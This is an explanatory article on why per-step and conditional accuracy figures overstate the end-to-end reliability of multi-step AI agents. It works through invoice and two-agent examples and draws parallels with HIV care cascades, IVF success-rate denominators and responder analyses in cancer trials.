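# How Step-by-Step Accuracy Figures Overstate the Reliability of Multi-Step AI Agents

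## What a chained metric is and how it differs from end-to-end success

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a large language model, that carries out a task in steps, such as making a decision or calling a tool, and uses the result of each step in the next. An agent for invoices might first decide what kind of goods or service an invoice covers and then work out the tax. Developers often report the accuracy of each step separately, and they often measure the later steps only on cases where the earlier decision was right or where they supplied the right decision themselves. These figures can all be high even when the agent gets a large share of invoices wrong.

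The same problem arose in medicine before it arose in AI. An HIV programme or fertility clinic can report a high success rate for a late stage of treatment if it counts only the people who got through the earlier stages.

An *upstream judgment* is an early decision that later steps, called *downstream steps*, take as given. *Error propagation* happens when an upstream error carries into downstream results. The *denominator* of a rate is the set of cases it is calculated over. A *chained metric* measures a downstream step only on cases where the upstream judgment was right or where testers replaced it with a correct one. The *end-to-end success rate* is the share of all cases entering the process that came out right.

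### Four figures for one agent

Santos (2026), in *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination*, tested several agents like the one in the invoice example on cross-border value-added tax. Each case needs five decisions: what the seller sold, which country's rules apply, the rate, any exemption, and whether the seller or buyer owes the tax. The last four depend on the first, the classification. Two steps are enough to show the arithmetic, so suppose the agent only classifies the invoice and then computes the tax. S1 means "the classification is right", and S2 means "the tax computation is right".

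Upstream accuracy is P(S1), the share of all invoices that the agent classifies correctly.

Conditional accuracy is P(S2 | S1). To measure it, a tester runs the agent, sets aside every invoice it misclassified, and calculates how often the tax is right on the rest.

Reference-input accuracy comes from a different experiment, in which the tester replaces the agent's classification with the correct one on every invoice and scores the tax step over all of them. The agent never runs from start to finish. This measure is also called gold-input, oracle, teacher-forced or stagewise accuracy. *TRACER* (2026), which compares ways of picking tools for an agent, explains that in teacher forcing the test harness records the agent's choice but passes the correct call forward, so a wrong choice at one step cannot corrupt the next. In a "free-running" test, the harness passes the agent's own choice forward,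 even if it is wrong.

End-to-end success is P(S1 and S2), over everything that came in.

These can lie very far apart. Manikshete, Gujarathi and colleagues (2026), in *A Hybrid Two-Stage Machine Learning Pipeline for Fault Detection and Classification*, built a two-stage system for power lines (plain classifiers, no language model) that first detects a fault and then names its type. They report second-stage accuracy on detected faults separately from end-to-end accuracy on everything, and warn readers against conflating the two. One class of fault in their data looks almost exactly like normal operation, and their anomaly detector alone caught 0.9% of it. Put a flawless classifier behind that detector and its conditional accuracy on those faults would be 100%. The system would get 0.9% of them right. (Manikshete and colleagues added a second detector for that class, and its end-to-end accuracy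 reached 95.8%.)

### The chain rule, and the formula people confuse it with

The figures that come from the agent's own run fit together exactly:

P(all steps right) = P(S1) × P(S2 | S1) × P(S3 | S1 and S2) × …

This is the chain rule of probability, and it doesn't require the steps to be independent. *I2O2I-Nav* (Shu, Li et al., 2026) reports results from 174 missions in which a simulated robot had to leave a building, travel outdoors, enter another building and find an object there. The reported percentages correspond to 79 missions that got out of the first building, 63 that also completed the outdoor leg, 33 that got into the second building and 7 that found the object. The end-to-end rate is therefore 79/174 × 63/79 × 33/63 × 7/33 = 7/174, or 4.0%. The intermediate counts cancel however strongly the failures depend on one another.

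The rule requires each factor to be measured on the cases that reached that stage, in the state in which they reached it. Le and Huynh (2026), in *X-LocVul*, write out the same rule for a system that flags vulnerable code, locates the faulty line and explains the fault. They point out that an explainer that scores well on correct inputs may not score well on the inputs the system itself produces. They also decline to multiply their own stage scores, because the scores came from different datasets.

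When Shu and colleagues tested their robot's object search alone, from a valid starting point, it found the object in 40.5% of episodes. When the robot had to get there itself, it found the object in 7 of 33 episodes, or 21%. Multiplying the four standalone rates gives 7.1%, but the robot completed the whole task in only 4.0% of episodes. Seven successes is a small number, and Shu and colleagues caution that such a gap doesn't by itself measure how much chaining lowers success, because starting positions, difficulty and step budgets differ between the two kinds of test. Those differences are also why the product of standalone rates shouldn't be used to forecast end-to-end success.

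A more popular formula is pⁿ, the probability that a task succeeds if each of its n steps succeeds with probability p. *The Six Sigma Agent* (Patel, Surendira and colleagues, 2026) gives a typical example, in which an agent with 99% accuracy per step finishes 90.4% of ten-step tasks and 36.6% of hundred-step tasks. The formula assumes that every step has the same success rate and that errors at different steps are independent, and neither assumption holds for most agents. *Maat* (Elina, 2026) uses pⁿ only as an intuition, because later agents reuse what earlier ones produced.

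Some developers allow for steps with different accuracies but still assume that the steps are independent. *CornViT* (2026) describes an image system that sorts corn kernels by purity, then shape, then orientation. The paper multiplies three separately measured accuracies (93.8%, 94.1% and 91.1%) to get about 80%, which it offers as a rough lower bound. But if all three rates held for the same kernels, the true figure could be anywhere from 79.0%, if no kernel had more than one error, to 91.1%, if the errors overlapped as much as possible. The estimate is therefore not a lower bound, though with rates this high it can't be much too optimistic. Only a test of the whole pipeline would give the true figure, and *CornViT* leaves that to future work.

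### A worked example with 1,000 cases

Suppose 1,000 invoices arrive, 800 easy and 200 hard. The agent classifies 95% of the easy ones and 50% of the hard ones correctly. When the classification is correct, the agent computes the right tax on 95% of the easy ones and 70% of the hard ones, whether the agent or a tester supplied the classification. A wrong classification always leads to a wrong result.

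| | Easy | Hard | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases that enter | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Upstream judgment right | 760 | 100 | 860 |
| Both steps right | 722 | 70 | 792 |
| Downstream step right when testers supply every classification | 760 | 140 | 900 |

Upstream accuracy is 86.0% (860 of 1,000), conditional accuracy is 92.1% (792 of 860), reference-input accuracy is 90.0% (900 of 1,000), and end-to-end success is 79.2% (792 of 1,000). Someone who sees only one of the two chained metrics would expect the agent to fail on about one invoice in ten, but it fails on about one in five.

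Conditional accuracy is higher than reference-input accuracy because it excludes invoices the agent misclassifies, and many of those are hard. Hard invoices make up 20% of all invoices but only 11.6% of those classified correctly (100 of 860), so the tax step is scored on an easier mix than the agent receives. If the classifier got worse and misclassified every hard invoice, conditional accuracy would rise to 95%, because only easy invoices would be left in the denominator, but end-to-end success would fall to 72.2%. A developer who tracked only conditional accuracy would record this change as an improvement.

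Now multiply upstream accuracy by reference-input accuracy, as someone with two separate test results might: 86% × 90% = 77.4%. That is below the true 79.2%, because the same invoices are hard at both steps. Many of the cases on which the tax step would have failed were already lost, and a case can only be lost once. The size of the gap follows from the set-up. It is the share of easy cases times the share of hard cases times the difference in success rate at each step:

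0.8 × 0.2 × (0.95 − 0.50) × (0.95 − 0.70) = 0.018

which is the missing 1.8 percentage points.

End-to-end success can also fall below the product of the two accuracies. If the classifier stays the same but the tax step succeeds on 87.5% of the invoices that are easy to classify and all of those that are hard to classify, reference-input accuracy is still 90.0% and upstream accuracy is still 86.0%, but end-to-end success is now 76.5%. Even together, then, those two figures don't determine how often the agent succeeds. Santos similarly points out that the true rate lies above the product of step accuracies when errors cluster on the same hard cases, and can lie below it when errors are scattered or arise in the handoff between steps.

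The example assumes that the tax step does equally well with a correct classification from either source. That assumption can fail for real agents, and then even which of the two chained metrics is higher may change. In a shorter test by Shu and colleagues, the robot had only to leave a building and travel to an outdoor goal. It got out in 42.5% of 200 episodes and completed the outdoor leg in 71.8% of those, for an overall success rate of 30.5%. On the outdoor task alone, it succeeded 76.0% of the time. Conditional accuracy (71.8%) was therefore lower than the standalone figure (76.0%), which is the closest measure in that benchmark to reference-input accuracy. One plausible reason is that in the combined task the robot began the outdoor leg wherever it had left the building, some distance from the start of its route.

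*When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) states that multiplying the steps' rates gives a guaranteed minimum if each rate holds from *every* correct state that earlier steps can produce. An average over standalone inputs doesn't meet this condition. For the 1,000 invoices, the rate that holds in every case is the 70% for hard cases, so the guaranteed minimum is 86% × 70% = 60.2%, which is safe but not very informative.

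The example treats every case with a wrong upstream judgment as a failure, which is too harsh because some agents notice errors and recover. In *Imaging-101* (2026), a test of coding agents on scientific image reconstruction, 3 of 22 tasks still came out right although both the plan and the code modules had failed their checks. For such agents, the chain rule still gives the share of cases with every step right, but the share with a right final result is somewhat higher.

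### Three sources of inflation

Step-level figures can make an agent look more reliable than it is, even when they are reported accurately. This happens when evaluators leave runs that failed at an earlier step out of the denominator, supply steps with correct inputs, or average over steps.

A metric can overstate reliability by leaving out runs that failed at an earlier step. *VERITAS* (Stoffl, Wiestler and Paetzold, 2026) describes a team of agents that takes a medical hypothesis, plans a study, outlines organs or tumours in MRI scans, writes and runs the statistics, and gives a verdict. Some runs break down before the verdict. With open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, 71.4% of completed runs gave the right verdict, but only 58.8% of all runs did. With stronger commercial models, the figures were 81.0% and 75.6%. The gap was largest on brain tumours, the harder of the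 two datasets, where the open-weight version fell from 49.0% to 33.7%. On heart scans, it fell by only three points.

The choice of denominator also changes which system scores higher. Stoffl and colleagues compared their system, VERITAS, with single models that by design always return an output, so the single models' scores already cover every run. The best single-model set-up was right in 66.0% of runs with an open-weight model and 76.6% with a commercial one. VERITAS scores higher than both when only its completed runs count, but lower than both when all its runs count. Stoffl and colleagues publish both versions, though the end-to-end one is in an appendix.

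**Supplying correct inputs.** Le and Huynh had two people rate explanations of 50 vulnerable pieces of code. The raters found the explainer's claims better supported when it received the correct line and the correct type of weakness than when it received only the line the system had predicted. Adding the predicted type of weakness to the predicted line improved none of the five qualities they rated. The deployed system, which has only predictions to work with, would therefore not have got the benefit of correct evidence. *Invocation-Level Reliability of Tool-Using Agents* (Noorain, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) deals with this by measuring each tool call twice, once after a correct history and once in the agent's own run.

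An agent that gets nine steps of a ten-step task right but fails the last has a step average of 90%, even though it hasn't completed the task. In *HealthAdminBench* (2026), a test on healthcare paperwork, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 89.7% of subtasks but 51.9% of tasks in the same setting. Shu and colleagues' long missions show the same pattern at lower rates, with 26.2% of stages completed on average and 4.0% of missions.

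A running count avoids much of this problem. *Beyond the All-in-One Agent* (2026), a benchmark of office workflows, reports "prefix accuracy", the share of *all* tasks in which every subtask so far is correct, measured after each subtask. In one family of three-part workflows, prefix accuracy was 61.4% after the second subtask and 24.5% after the third, so six in ten of the tasks that were correct through the second subtask failed at the third.

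## HIV treatment: three percentages near 90 and one of 74

Prefix accuracy has a close counterpart in HIV treatment, called the care cascade. People with HIV need to be diagnosed and then take antiretroviral drugs, and the drugs must lower the amount of virus in their blood (the viral load) to a low level. In its *Global AIDS Brief* (2026), UNAIDS, the UN programme on HIV and AIDS, counts a viral load of 1,000 copies per millilitre or less as suppressed. People with a suppressed viral load are healthier and have almost no risk of passing the virus to a sexual partner. The cascade's end-to-end success rate is the share of all people with HIV whose viral load is suppressed.

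A US government post, *HIV/AIDS Treatment Cascade Helps Identify Gaps in Care, Retention* (2012), credits the cascade model to Edward Gardner and his co-authors. *The Spectrum of Engagement in HIV Care* (Gardner, McLees and colleagues, 2011) estimated that 79% of the 1.1 million people with HIV in the United States knew they had it, and that half of those were in regular care. Of the people in care, 80% needed drugs by the standards of the time, 75% of those received them, and 80% of the people treated had an undetectable viral load. Only one of these five figures is below 75%, but their product is 19%, or about 210,000 people.

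Gardner and colleagues took the rates from different studies because they knew of no study that had followed one group of patients through the whole cascade. They also note that the same people tend to have trouble at several steps. The 19% is therefore a rough estimate.

The UN's targets are nested in the same way. UNAIDS's *Ambitious treatment targets* set a goal that by 2020, 90% of people with HIV would know their status, 90% of those diagnosed would be on treatment, and 90% of those on treatment would have a suppressed viral load. Meeting all three targets would mean viral suppression in 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 73% of people with HIV, a figure UNAIDS gave alongside the targets. UNAIDS (2020) reported that the actual share in 2019 was about 59%.

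For 2025 the targets rose to 95–95–95, which multiply to 86%. If a country meets all three exactly, one in seven people with HIV there still lacks viral suppression. In UNAIDS's *Global HIV Target Setting for 2030* (2025), an expert group recommended adding a target of viral suppression in 90% of all people with HIV by 2030, including those undiagnosed or untreated. Meeting it with three equal steps would require about 96.5% at each.

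### The figures for 2025

UNAIDS's *Global HIV statistics* (2026) gives the results for 2025 on both denominators, with uncertainty ranges in brackets.

| | Share of those who passed the step before | Share of all people with HIV |
|---|---|---|
| Know their status | 88% (67 to >98) | 88% (67 to >98) |
| On treatment | 89% (67 to >98) | 78% (59 to 94) |
| Virally suppressed | 95% (72 to >98) | 74% (64 to 86) |

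The treatment and suppression rates in the middle column are equivalent to conditional accuracy, so the chain rule gives an overall rate of 0.88 × 0.89 × 0.95 = 0.744. The world met the suppression target but missed the other two by six or seven points, which left the overall rate 12 points below the 86% implied by the three targets.

About 41.0 million people were living with HIV in 2025, and 32.1 million of them were on treatment. UNAIDS's *40+20 Call for Action* puts the number with a suppressed viral load at 30.2 million. That leaves 10.8 million without suppression: about 5.0 million who didn't know they had HIV, 3.9 million who knew but weren't on treatment, and 1.9 million whose treatment hadn't suppressed the virus. The 95% figure accounts for only the last group.

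The percentage for a single step can also hide differences between groups. Among people on treatment, 95% of both women and men have a suppressed viral load. But 91% of women with HIV know their status and 92% of those are on treatment, while both figures are 86% for men. Multiplying the three percentages gives a suppression rate of about 80% for all women with HIV and 70% for all men with HIV.

Outcomes are much worse for children. Of those under 15 with HIV, 65% (46 to 93) have been diagnosed. Of those diagnosed, 84% (59 to >98) are on treatment, and 85% (60 to >98) of those on treatment have a suppressed viral load. Although the last two figures are above 80%, the product of all three is 46%, so more than half of the 1.3 million children with HIV do not have a suppressed viral load.

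### Which step limits the total

The total is the product of the three steps' rates, P = p₁ × p₂ × p₃. If one step's rate pₖ rises by a percentage point and the others stay the same, P rises by P/pₖ points, so the gain is largest at the step with the smallest pₖ. With the 2025 figures, one more point of diagnosis adds 0.85 points to the total, compared with 0.84 for treatment and 0.78 for suppression.

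Raising diagnosis from 88% to 95% would give 0.95 × 0.89 × 0.95 = 80.3%, a gain of 5.9 points or about 2.4 million people. Raising treatment from 89% to 95% would give 0.88 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 79.4%, a gain of 5.0 points or about 2.1 million people. The first gain is larger mainly because diagnosis would rise seven points and treatment only six. The two rates are too close, and their ranges too wide, to show which step is weaker.

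For children, raising diagnosis to 95% would lift the total from 46% to 68%, while raising treatment to 95% would lift it only to 52%.

Gardner and colleagues ran a similar exercise on their US figures, raising one step at a time to 90%, and concluded that improving any single step would have minimal impact. This is fair for diagnosis, where the improvement would have raised the total from 19% to 22%, and for suppression, where it would have raised the total to 21%. But improving the weakest step, regular care, would have done far more than improving any other. Getting 90% of diagnosed people into regular care, up from 50%, would have raised the total to 34%. Even with diagnosis, care, treatment and suppression all at 90%, about 34% of people with HIV would still have had detectable virus.

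These calculations assume that changing one rate leaves the others unchanged, which may not be true. The people whom testing programmes find last may be harder to get onto treatment than those they found earlier. If diagnosis rises to 95% but only 70% of the newly diagnosed start treatment, and the usual 95% of those reach suppression, the total rises by 4.7 points instead of 5.9. That is less than the 5.0 points gained by raising the treatment rate instead. Raising the treatment rate adds more whenever fewer than about 75% of the newly diagnosed start treatment.

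In that scenario the treatment rate among diagnosed people also *falls*, from 89% to just under 88%, even though 2 million more people are on treatment. An official who watched only that rate would think that a successful testing campaign had made things worse. (The calculation also ignores cost. A point of diagnosis might be much more expensive than a point of treatment, or much cheaper.)

### Two denominators, one of them estimated

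Publishing both columns is good practice, but not everyone does it. *Cervical Cancer Screening Cascade for women living with HIV*, a study from a clinic in Zimbabwe, calls the two approaches "changing-denominator" and "fixed-denominator". Of 372 women who screened positive, 78.0% received treatment within six months, 79.7% of those treated came back for follow-up, and 58.9% of those who came back had a documented negative result. With all 372 women as the fixed denominator, the last figure is 37%.

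Even with a fixed denominator, a cascade that starts at diagnosis leaves out people who don't know they have HIV. In *The HIV care cascade in sub-Saharan Africa*, a review of 82 studies, the most common denominator for staying in care in one-off surveys was people with a diagnosis. Several US cascades in *The HIV care cascade*, an earlier review, also start at diagnosis. One of them covers 338,959 people in 19 states and other jurisdictions.

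Including people who don't know they have HIV requires an estimate, because nobody can count them. UNAIDS makes that estimate by combining programme records, such as clinics' counts of the people they treat, with a model of the epidemic. Its range for the total number of people living with HIV is 35.3 to 47.5 million.

*Uptake of Home-Based HIV Testing, Linkage to Care, and Community Attitudes* reports on a trial in rural KwaZulu-Natal, South Africa. Of an estimated 3,933 people with HIV in the trial area, 2,706 had a diagnosis, 1,898 of those had ever been in care, and 1,343 of those had ever reached viral suppression. About 70% of the people who reached each step completed it, so only 34.1% of all those with HIV completed all three.

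The researchers calculated the 3,933 by applying the HIV rate among residents whose status they knew (30.5%) to all 12,894 residents. The true overall percentage was below 34.1% if HIV was more common among the residents they couldn't test, and above 34.1% if it was less common.

The published range around the global 74% is probably too narrow. Dividing the 30.2 million people with suppression by the highest and lowest estimates of people living with HIV gives 64% and 86%, which match the limits in the table. The range therefore seems to allow for error in the number of people with HIV but not in the number with suppression. The range for treatment (59% to 94%) is about what one gets by allowing for error in both the number with HIV and the number treated, which UNAIDS puts at 28.2 to 33.4 million. As a result, the lower limit for suppression is five points above the lower limit for treatment,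 although everyone in the suppression count is on treatment.

Multiplying the lower limits of the three step rates gives 32%, which is far too pessimistic because some errors cancel in the product. If UNAIDS has overestimated the number of people with a diagnosis, for example, the diagnosis rate is too high but the treatment rate is too low.

UNAIDS found that in 17 of the 105 countries that reported on viral load testing, fewer than half of the people on treatment had a test in the past year. People who miss tests may also be more likely to miss doses, so a suppression rate based on those who were tested may be too high.

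### A target in millions of people

In its *Political Declaration on HIV/AIDS* (2026), the UN General Assembly acknowledged that the world had missed its 2025 targets. Eleven countries had met the 95–95–95 targets, according to UNAIDS's *Global HIV response falters as reemergence looms* (2026). Those targets now run to 2030. In *The Global AIDS Strategy for 2026–2031* (2026), UNAIDS also aims to have 40 million people "on HIV treatment and virally suppressed" by 2030.

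The wording of the goal varies between documents. UNAIDS's *The 2026 UN Political Declaration on HIV/AIDS* (2026) describes it as 40 million people on treatment, 38 million of them with a suppressed viral load. This version is probably the intended one, since 38 million is 95% of 40 million, but the versions differ by two million people.

Either version requires more than 95–95–95 does. With 41 million people living with HIV, as in 2025, meeting the three percentages exactly would mean 37.0 million people on treatment and 35.2 million virally suppressed. The percentages would produce 40 million and 38 million only if about 44 million people had HIV, and the expert group on the 2030 targets expected about 40 million. The 38 million figure is closer to the group's proposed 90% target, which would produce it if 42 million people had HIV.

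Stating the target as a number of people prevents one misreading of progress. The viral suppression rate among people on treatment can rise because patients who were doing badly have dropped out, but the number of people with suppression can't rise that way. A count also makes it harder to rely on improving results for people already on treatment, which are already good. Going from 30.2 to 38 million means 7.8 million more people with suppression, and perfect results for everyone now on treatment would supply only 1.9 million of them. The other 5.9 million have to come from people who aren't on treatment today. The number on treatment would have to grow by about 1.6 million a year, and in 2025 it grew by 1.0 million.

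The drawback of the 40 million target is that it is fixed. If new infections push the number of people with HIV well above the forecast, the world could reach the target and still leave millions untreated. Knowing whether that has happened still requires an estimate of how many people have HIV in total.

### Missing patients and wrong answers

The cascade differs from an AI agent in what happens after a failure at the first step. A person with undiagnosed HIV doesn't go on to receive treatment, so no clinic records them as treated. They are included in the global estimate of 41.0 million people with HIV but not in the 32.1 million on treatment. They can still enter the cascade later if they take a test. People who drop out at later steps can also return. Gardner and colleagues cite three European studies in which 27% to 60% of patients who had left care came back within one to two years.

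An agent that makes a wrong judgment early on usually continues to the next step. In the example of 1,000 invoices, the agent misclassified 140 and then computed a tax figure for those too. Its log would list 1,000 completed cases without marking the 140 as different. Nobody would know to send those invoices back until someone checked the classifications against correct answers.

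## IVF trials: success per transfer and success per woman

In vitro fertilisation (IVF) is another chain of steps that people can leave at any point. A woman takes hormones to stimulate her ovaries, a doctor collects the eggs, and a laboratory fertilises them and grows the embryos for a few days. The doctor then transfers one or more embryos to her womb, and the clinic may freeze others for later attempts. She may not become pregnant, and a pregnancy may not end in a live birth.

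Suppose 100 women start treatment. Of these, 92 reach egg collection, 80 have a transfer, 32 become pregnant and 24 have a baby. The live birth rate is 24% per woman who started, 26% per egg collection and 30% per transfer. A clinic that counts pregnancies instead of births can advertise a success rate of 40% per transfer.

### 815 ways to report a result

Wilkinson, Roberts and colleagues (2016), in *No common denominator*, looked at how 142 randomised IVF trials from 2013 and 2014 reported their results. After merging similar items, they counted 361 numerators and 87 denominators, which the trials combined in 815 ways. Only 203 of those combinations appeared in more than one trial. The median trial reported 11 outcomes. Wilkinson and Stocking (2021), in *Study design flaws and statistical challenges in evaluating fertility treatments*, warn that having so many outcomes to choose from makes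 it easy to report selectively.

Of the 52 trials that reported live births, only 22 calculated the rate over everyone randomised. Twenty-three did not, and the reviewers couldn't tell for six, which leaves one trial unaccounted for. Seventeen trials counted only women who reached transfer or, in two cases, egg collection. These trials left out a median of 8% of participants, and one left out 38%.

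Leaving out 8% of women, none of whom had a baby, raises a live birth rate from 24% to 26%. If this happens in only one arm of a trial, the two-point difference is about as large as many real treatment effects. Wilkinson, Huang and colleagues write in *The implications of outcome truncation in reproductive medicine RCTs* that fertility treatments typically change live birth rates by a few percentage points.

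Many trials don't report live births. *The presence, clarity, and consistency of definitions in pregnancy outcomes* (2025) covers 1,425 infertility trials published between 2012 and 2023. Of these, 95.4% reported clinical pregnancy and 34.0% reported live birth. The share reporting live birth rose from 23.1% in 2012 to 33.7% in 2023. Only 41.1% of the trials that reported live births defined the term, and where a definition set a minimum length of pregnancy, it ranged from 20 to 37 weeks. The "live births per woman" figures from two trials can therefore rest on different definitions of live birth.

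Patients face the same problem when they choose a clinic. In *Direct-to-consumer advertising of success rates for medically assisted reproduction*, a review of clinic websites, 42% of clinics gave live births per cycle started, 21% gave them per transfer, and 6% gave a live birth rate without stating any denominator. (Some clinics gave more than one figure, and about half gave no live birth rate.)

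### How the treatment selects who reaches transfer

Late denominators are more misleading when researchers compare two treatments. Apart from chance differences, randomisation makes the two groups alike at the start in age, health and anything else that affects the outcome, including factors nobody has measured. But this holds only for the full groups. If the treatment affects who reaches transfer, the women who reach it in one arm may be quite different from those who reach it in the other.

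The dispute over preimplantation genetic testing for aneuploidy (PGT-A) is largely about whether to measure success per transfer or per woman. A laboratory takes a few cells from each embryo and checks them for missing or extra chromosomes, and the clinic avoids transferring embryos with an abnormal result. Some women are then left with no embryo to transfer.

Suppose a trial has two arms of 100 women. In each, 60 women have a 40% chance of a baby if they have a transfer, and the other 40 have a 10% chance. In the control arm everyone has a transfer, and 28 women have a baby. In the other arm, a useless test stops 20 of the 40 women with poor prospects from having a transfer, and 26 women have a baby. The test seems to help when success is measured per transfer, because the rate rises from 28% to 32.5% (26 of 80), but it reduces the share of women who have a baby from 28% to 26%.

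*Intention-to-treat* analysis avoids this error. It counts all participants in the group they were randomly assigned to, whether or not they completed the treatment, so a woman who never reaches transfer counts as not having had a live birth.

*Conflicting Conclusions in PGT-A* (Pasotti, Petersen and colleagues, 2026) pooled 11 studies of the test, not all of them randomised. In the four studies that counted live births per started cycle or egg collection, the rates were almost equal, at 54.7% with the test and 54.0% without (relative risk 1.04, 95% confidence interval 0.91 to 1.18). In the seven that counted them only per transfer, the relative risk was 1.21 in favour of the test (1.05 to 1.40). Pasotti and colleagues attribute the apparent benefit to selection bias. They are probably right, but the two results come from different studies with different patients, so more than the denominator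 differs between them. Calculating both rates from the same trials would be a cleaner check.

Defenders of PGT-A can reply that it spares women futile procedures and miscarriages by identifying transfers that would have failed anyway. Wilkinson and Stocking answer that this requires a nearly perfect test that doesn't affect the embryo's chances. They say a trial supporting the claim would have to show that live births are not materially lower with the test and that there are fewer miscarriages per woman randomised.

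Intention-to-treat requires the denominator to be fixed before the treatment under study can affect it, but the count doesn't have to start at the first hormone injection. To study something a doctor does at transfer, researchers can randomise women on the day of transfer, and the success rate per woman having a transfer then covers everyone randomised.

A bigger limitation is that some outcomes exist only for people who reach a late step. A woman who doesn't give birth has no birthweight to record, and only a pregnant woman can miscarry. *Hyaluronic Acid Enriched Medium for Embryo Transfer* gives a hypothetical example with two groups of 100 women. The first has 60 pregnancies, 12 losses and 48 births, and the second has 30 pregnancies, 6 losses and 24 births. Per woman, the first group has twice the risk of losing a pregnancy (12% against 6%), but only because twice as many women became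 pregnant. Per pregnancy, the risk is 20% in both. The per-pregnancy risk is the more sensible description here, though the groups still aren't comparable if different kinds of women became pregnant in each.

### The case for counting embryos

Some fertility specialists have argued for an even later denominator. *Is meaningful reporting of national IVF outcome data possible?* (2010) recommends comparing clinics by live births per 100 embryos transferred. Clinics have different policies on reporting the cycles they start. If the clinic in the first example didn't report its 20 women without a transfer, its 24 births would give a success rate of 30% per cycle "started" instead of 24%, but its births per embryo transferred would stay the same.

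Clinics also transfer different numbers of embryos at a time. A clinic that transfers two will tend to have more births per woman, and more twins, than an equally skilled clinic that transfers one. A rate per embryo adjusts for this.

These are real problems, but counting embryos reintroduces selection. The figures leave out women with no embryo to transfer, and a clinic can raise its rate by transferring only its most promising embryos. Embryos from the same woman also tend to have similar prospects, so 200 embryos from 100 women provide less information than 200 unrelated ones. Wilkinson and Stocking list ignoring this similarity as a recurring error, and add that the number of embryos a woman contributes is itself informative.

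A shared rule for when a cycle starts would deal with inconsistent records more directly. The 2010 paper partly does this, since it also recommends that clinics publish their policies on which patients they include and when they cancel a cycle. Births per embryo might still be a useful benchmark for clinics with similar patients, as the paper intended, but it is a poor way to decide whether a treatment works.

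### Patients whose tumours shrank

Cancer researchers had run into the same problem decades earlier. Reports of chemotherapy trials often compared the survival of responders (patients whose tumours shrank) with that of non-responders. Longer survival among responders didn't show that the treatment had prolonged their lives, because they may have been patients who would have lived longer anyway, and because a patient had to live long enough for a response to show.

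By the 1980s many statisticians had criticised this comparison. Brincker (1987) argued in *Problems associated with comparisons of response-defined subsets of patients in randomized trials* that comparing the responders in one arm with those in the other is also biased.

In Brincker's constructed example, treatments A and B each go to 30 patients. In both groups, one patient's cancer progresses at 30 months, one at 29, and so on down to one month, but 18 patients respond to A and only 12 to B. The six patients in each group who progress after 13 to 18 months have the shortest times among A's responders but the longest among B's non-responders. Median time to progression is therefore three months longer under B, both among responders (24.5 months against 21.5) and among non-responders (9.5 against 6.5). B looks better in both subgroups, even though A shrinks more tumours and the overall times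 are the same.

Brincker also gives rough figures for advanced breast cancer. About 30% of patients respond to removal of the ovaries, and about half of those are still in remission after a year. About 60% respond to a combination of three chemotherapy drugs, but about 30% of those are in remission after a year. Surgery looks much better among responders, but out of all patients it keeps about 15% in remission for a year, compared with about 18% for chemotherapy.

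Fertility researchers can make a similar mistake when they measure time to birth. Wilkinson and Stocking illustrate this with two treatments, A and B, of up to three attempts each. One woman in six has a baby under treatment A, and four in six do under treatment B. If researchers average the time to birth over mothers only, A looks faster, although more women have a baby at the first attempt under B.

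### Two agents and a reversed ranking

The same reversal can occur with AI agents. Suppose a tester gives agents A and B the same 1,000 cases, and the final result in each case can be correct only if the upstream judgment is correct.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Upstream judgment right | 900 | 600 |
| Both steps right | 765 | 564 |
| Conditional accuracy | 85% | 94% |
| End-to-end success rate | 76.5% | 56.4% |

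A buyer who went by conditional accuracy would choose B and get 201 fewer correct results per 1,000 cases.

End-to-end success is the counterpart of intention-to-treat here, and it settles which agent to buy. It doesn't settle which agent has the better downstream step. B's nine-point lead may be genuine, or B may simply be getting easier cases through. Suppose A gets the upstream judgment right on all 600 cases that B does, plus another 300. Two quite different situations then fit the totals exactly:

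| Upstream judgment right | Cases | Finished by B | Finished by A, if its downstream step is as good as B's | Finished by A, if its downstream step is worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| For both agents | 600 | 564 | 564 | 510 |
| For A only | 300 | 0 | 201 | 255 |
| For neither | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All cases | 1,000 | 564 | 765 | 765 |

To tell them apart, the tester has to compare the agents on the 600 cases that both got right upstream. If A finishes 564 of them, the two downstream steps do equally well, and A's lower conditional accuracy comes entirely from the 300 cases that B got wrong upstream. If A finishes only 510, B's downstream step is better on these cases.

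### Comparing only the cases that pass either way

Statisticians call this approach *principal stratification*. They sort people by what would happen to them under each treatment. For a trial in which some patients die before researchers can measure the outcome, *Uncovering treatment effect heterogeneity in pragmatic gerontology trials* lists four groups: those who would survive either way, those who would survive only if treated, those who would survive only if untreated, and those who would die either way. Researchers then compare the outcomes of treated and untreated patients in the first group, the "always-survivors". The treatment a patient gets doesn't change which group they belong to, so it can't affect who is in the comparison.

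Nobody can tell who the always-survivors are, because each patient's outcome is observable under only one treatment, as *Statistical methods and graphical displays of quality of life with survival outcomes* points out. If researchers assume that the treatment never causes a death, everyone who survives without it must be an always-survivor. But the survivors in the treated group are still a mixture of always-survivors and patients saved by the treatment. Separating them takes further assumptions. *Estimating treatment effects in trials with outcome data truncated by death* notes that the assumptions behind such methods are untestable and recommends checking how far the results depend on them.

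Even a good estimate may not help a doctor much. *Hazards Constitute Key Quantities for Analyzing, Interpreting and Understanding Time‐to‐Event Data* reports the criticism that a doctor choosing a treatment can't see which group a patient belongs to, and favors studying the effect of the treatment decision on the whole population.

A plain comparison of the people who got through may do little harm. Wilkinson, Huang and colleagues simulated fertility trials and found that the bias was usually modest when the treatment had a realistic, small effect on who became pregnant or gave birth. Exceptions included small trials with yes-or-no outcomes such as miscarriage. For yes-or-no outcomes, the bias was also substantial in larger trials when the treatment multiplied the odds of getting through by five, which was meant as an implausible extreme for a fertility treatment. Agents can differ by more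 than that. The odds of a correct upstream judgment are 9 to 1 for A and 1.5 to 1 for B, a factor of six.

Unlike doctors, testers of agents can run both agents on every case and see which cases both got right upstream. (An agent may answer differently on a second run, so a few cases could change groups, and repeated runs would show how many.) A developer could use the downstream results on these shared cases to decide whether to put B's downstream step after A's upstream step. But the developer can't tell from the 600 shared cases how B's step would do on the 300 that only A gets through. To find out, the developer would have to give B's step the correct upstream result on those 300 cases too.

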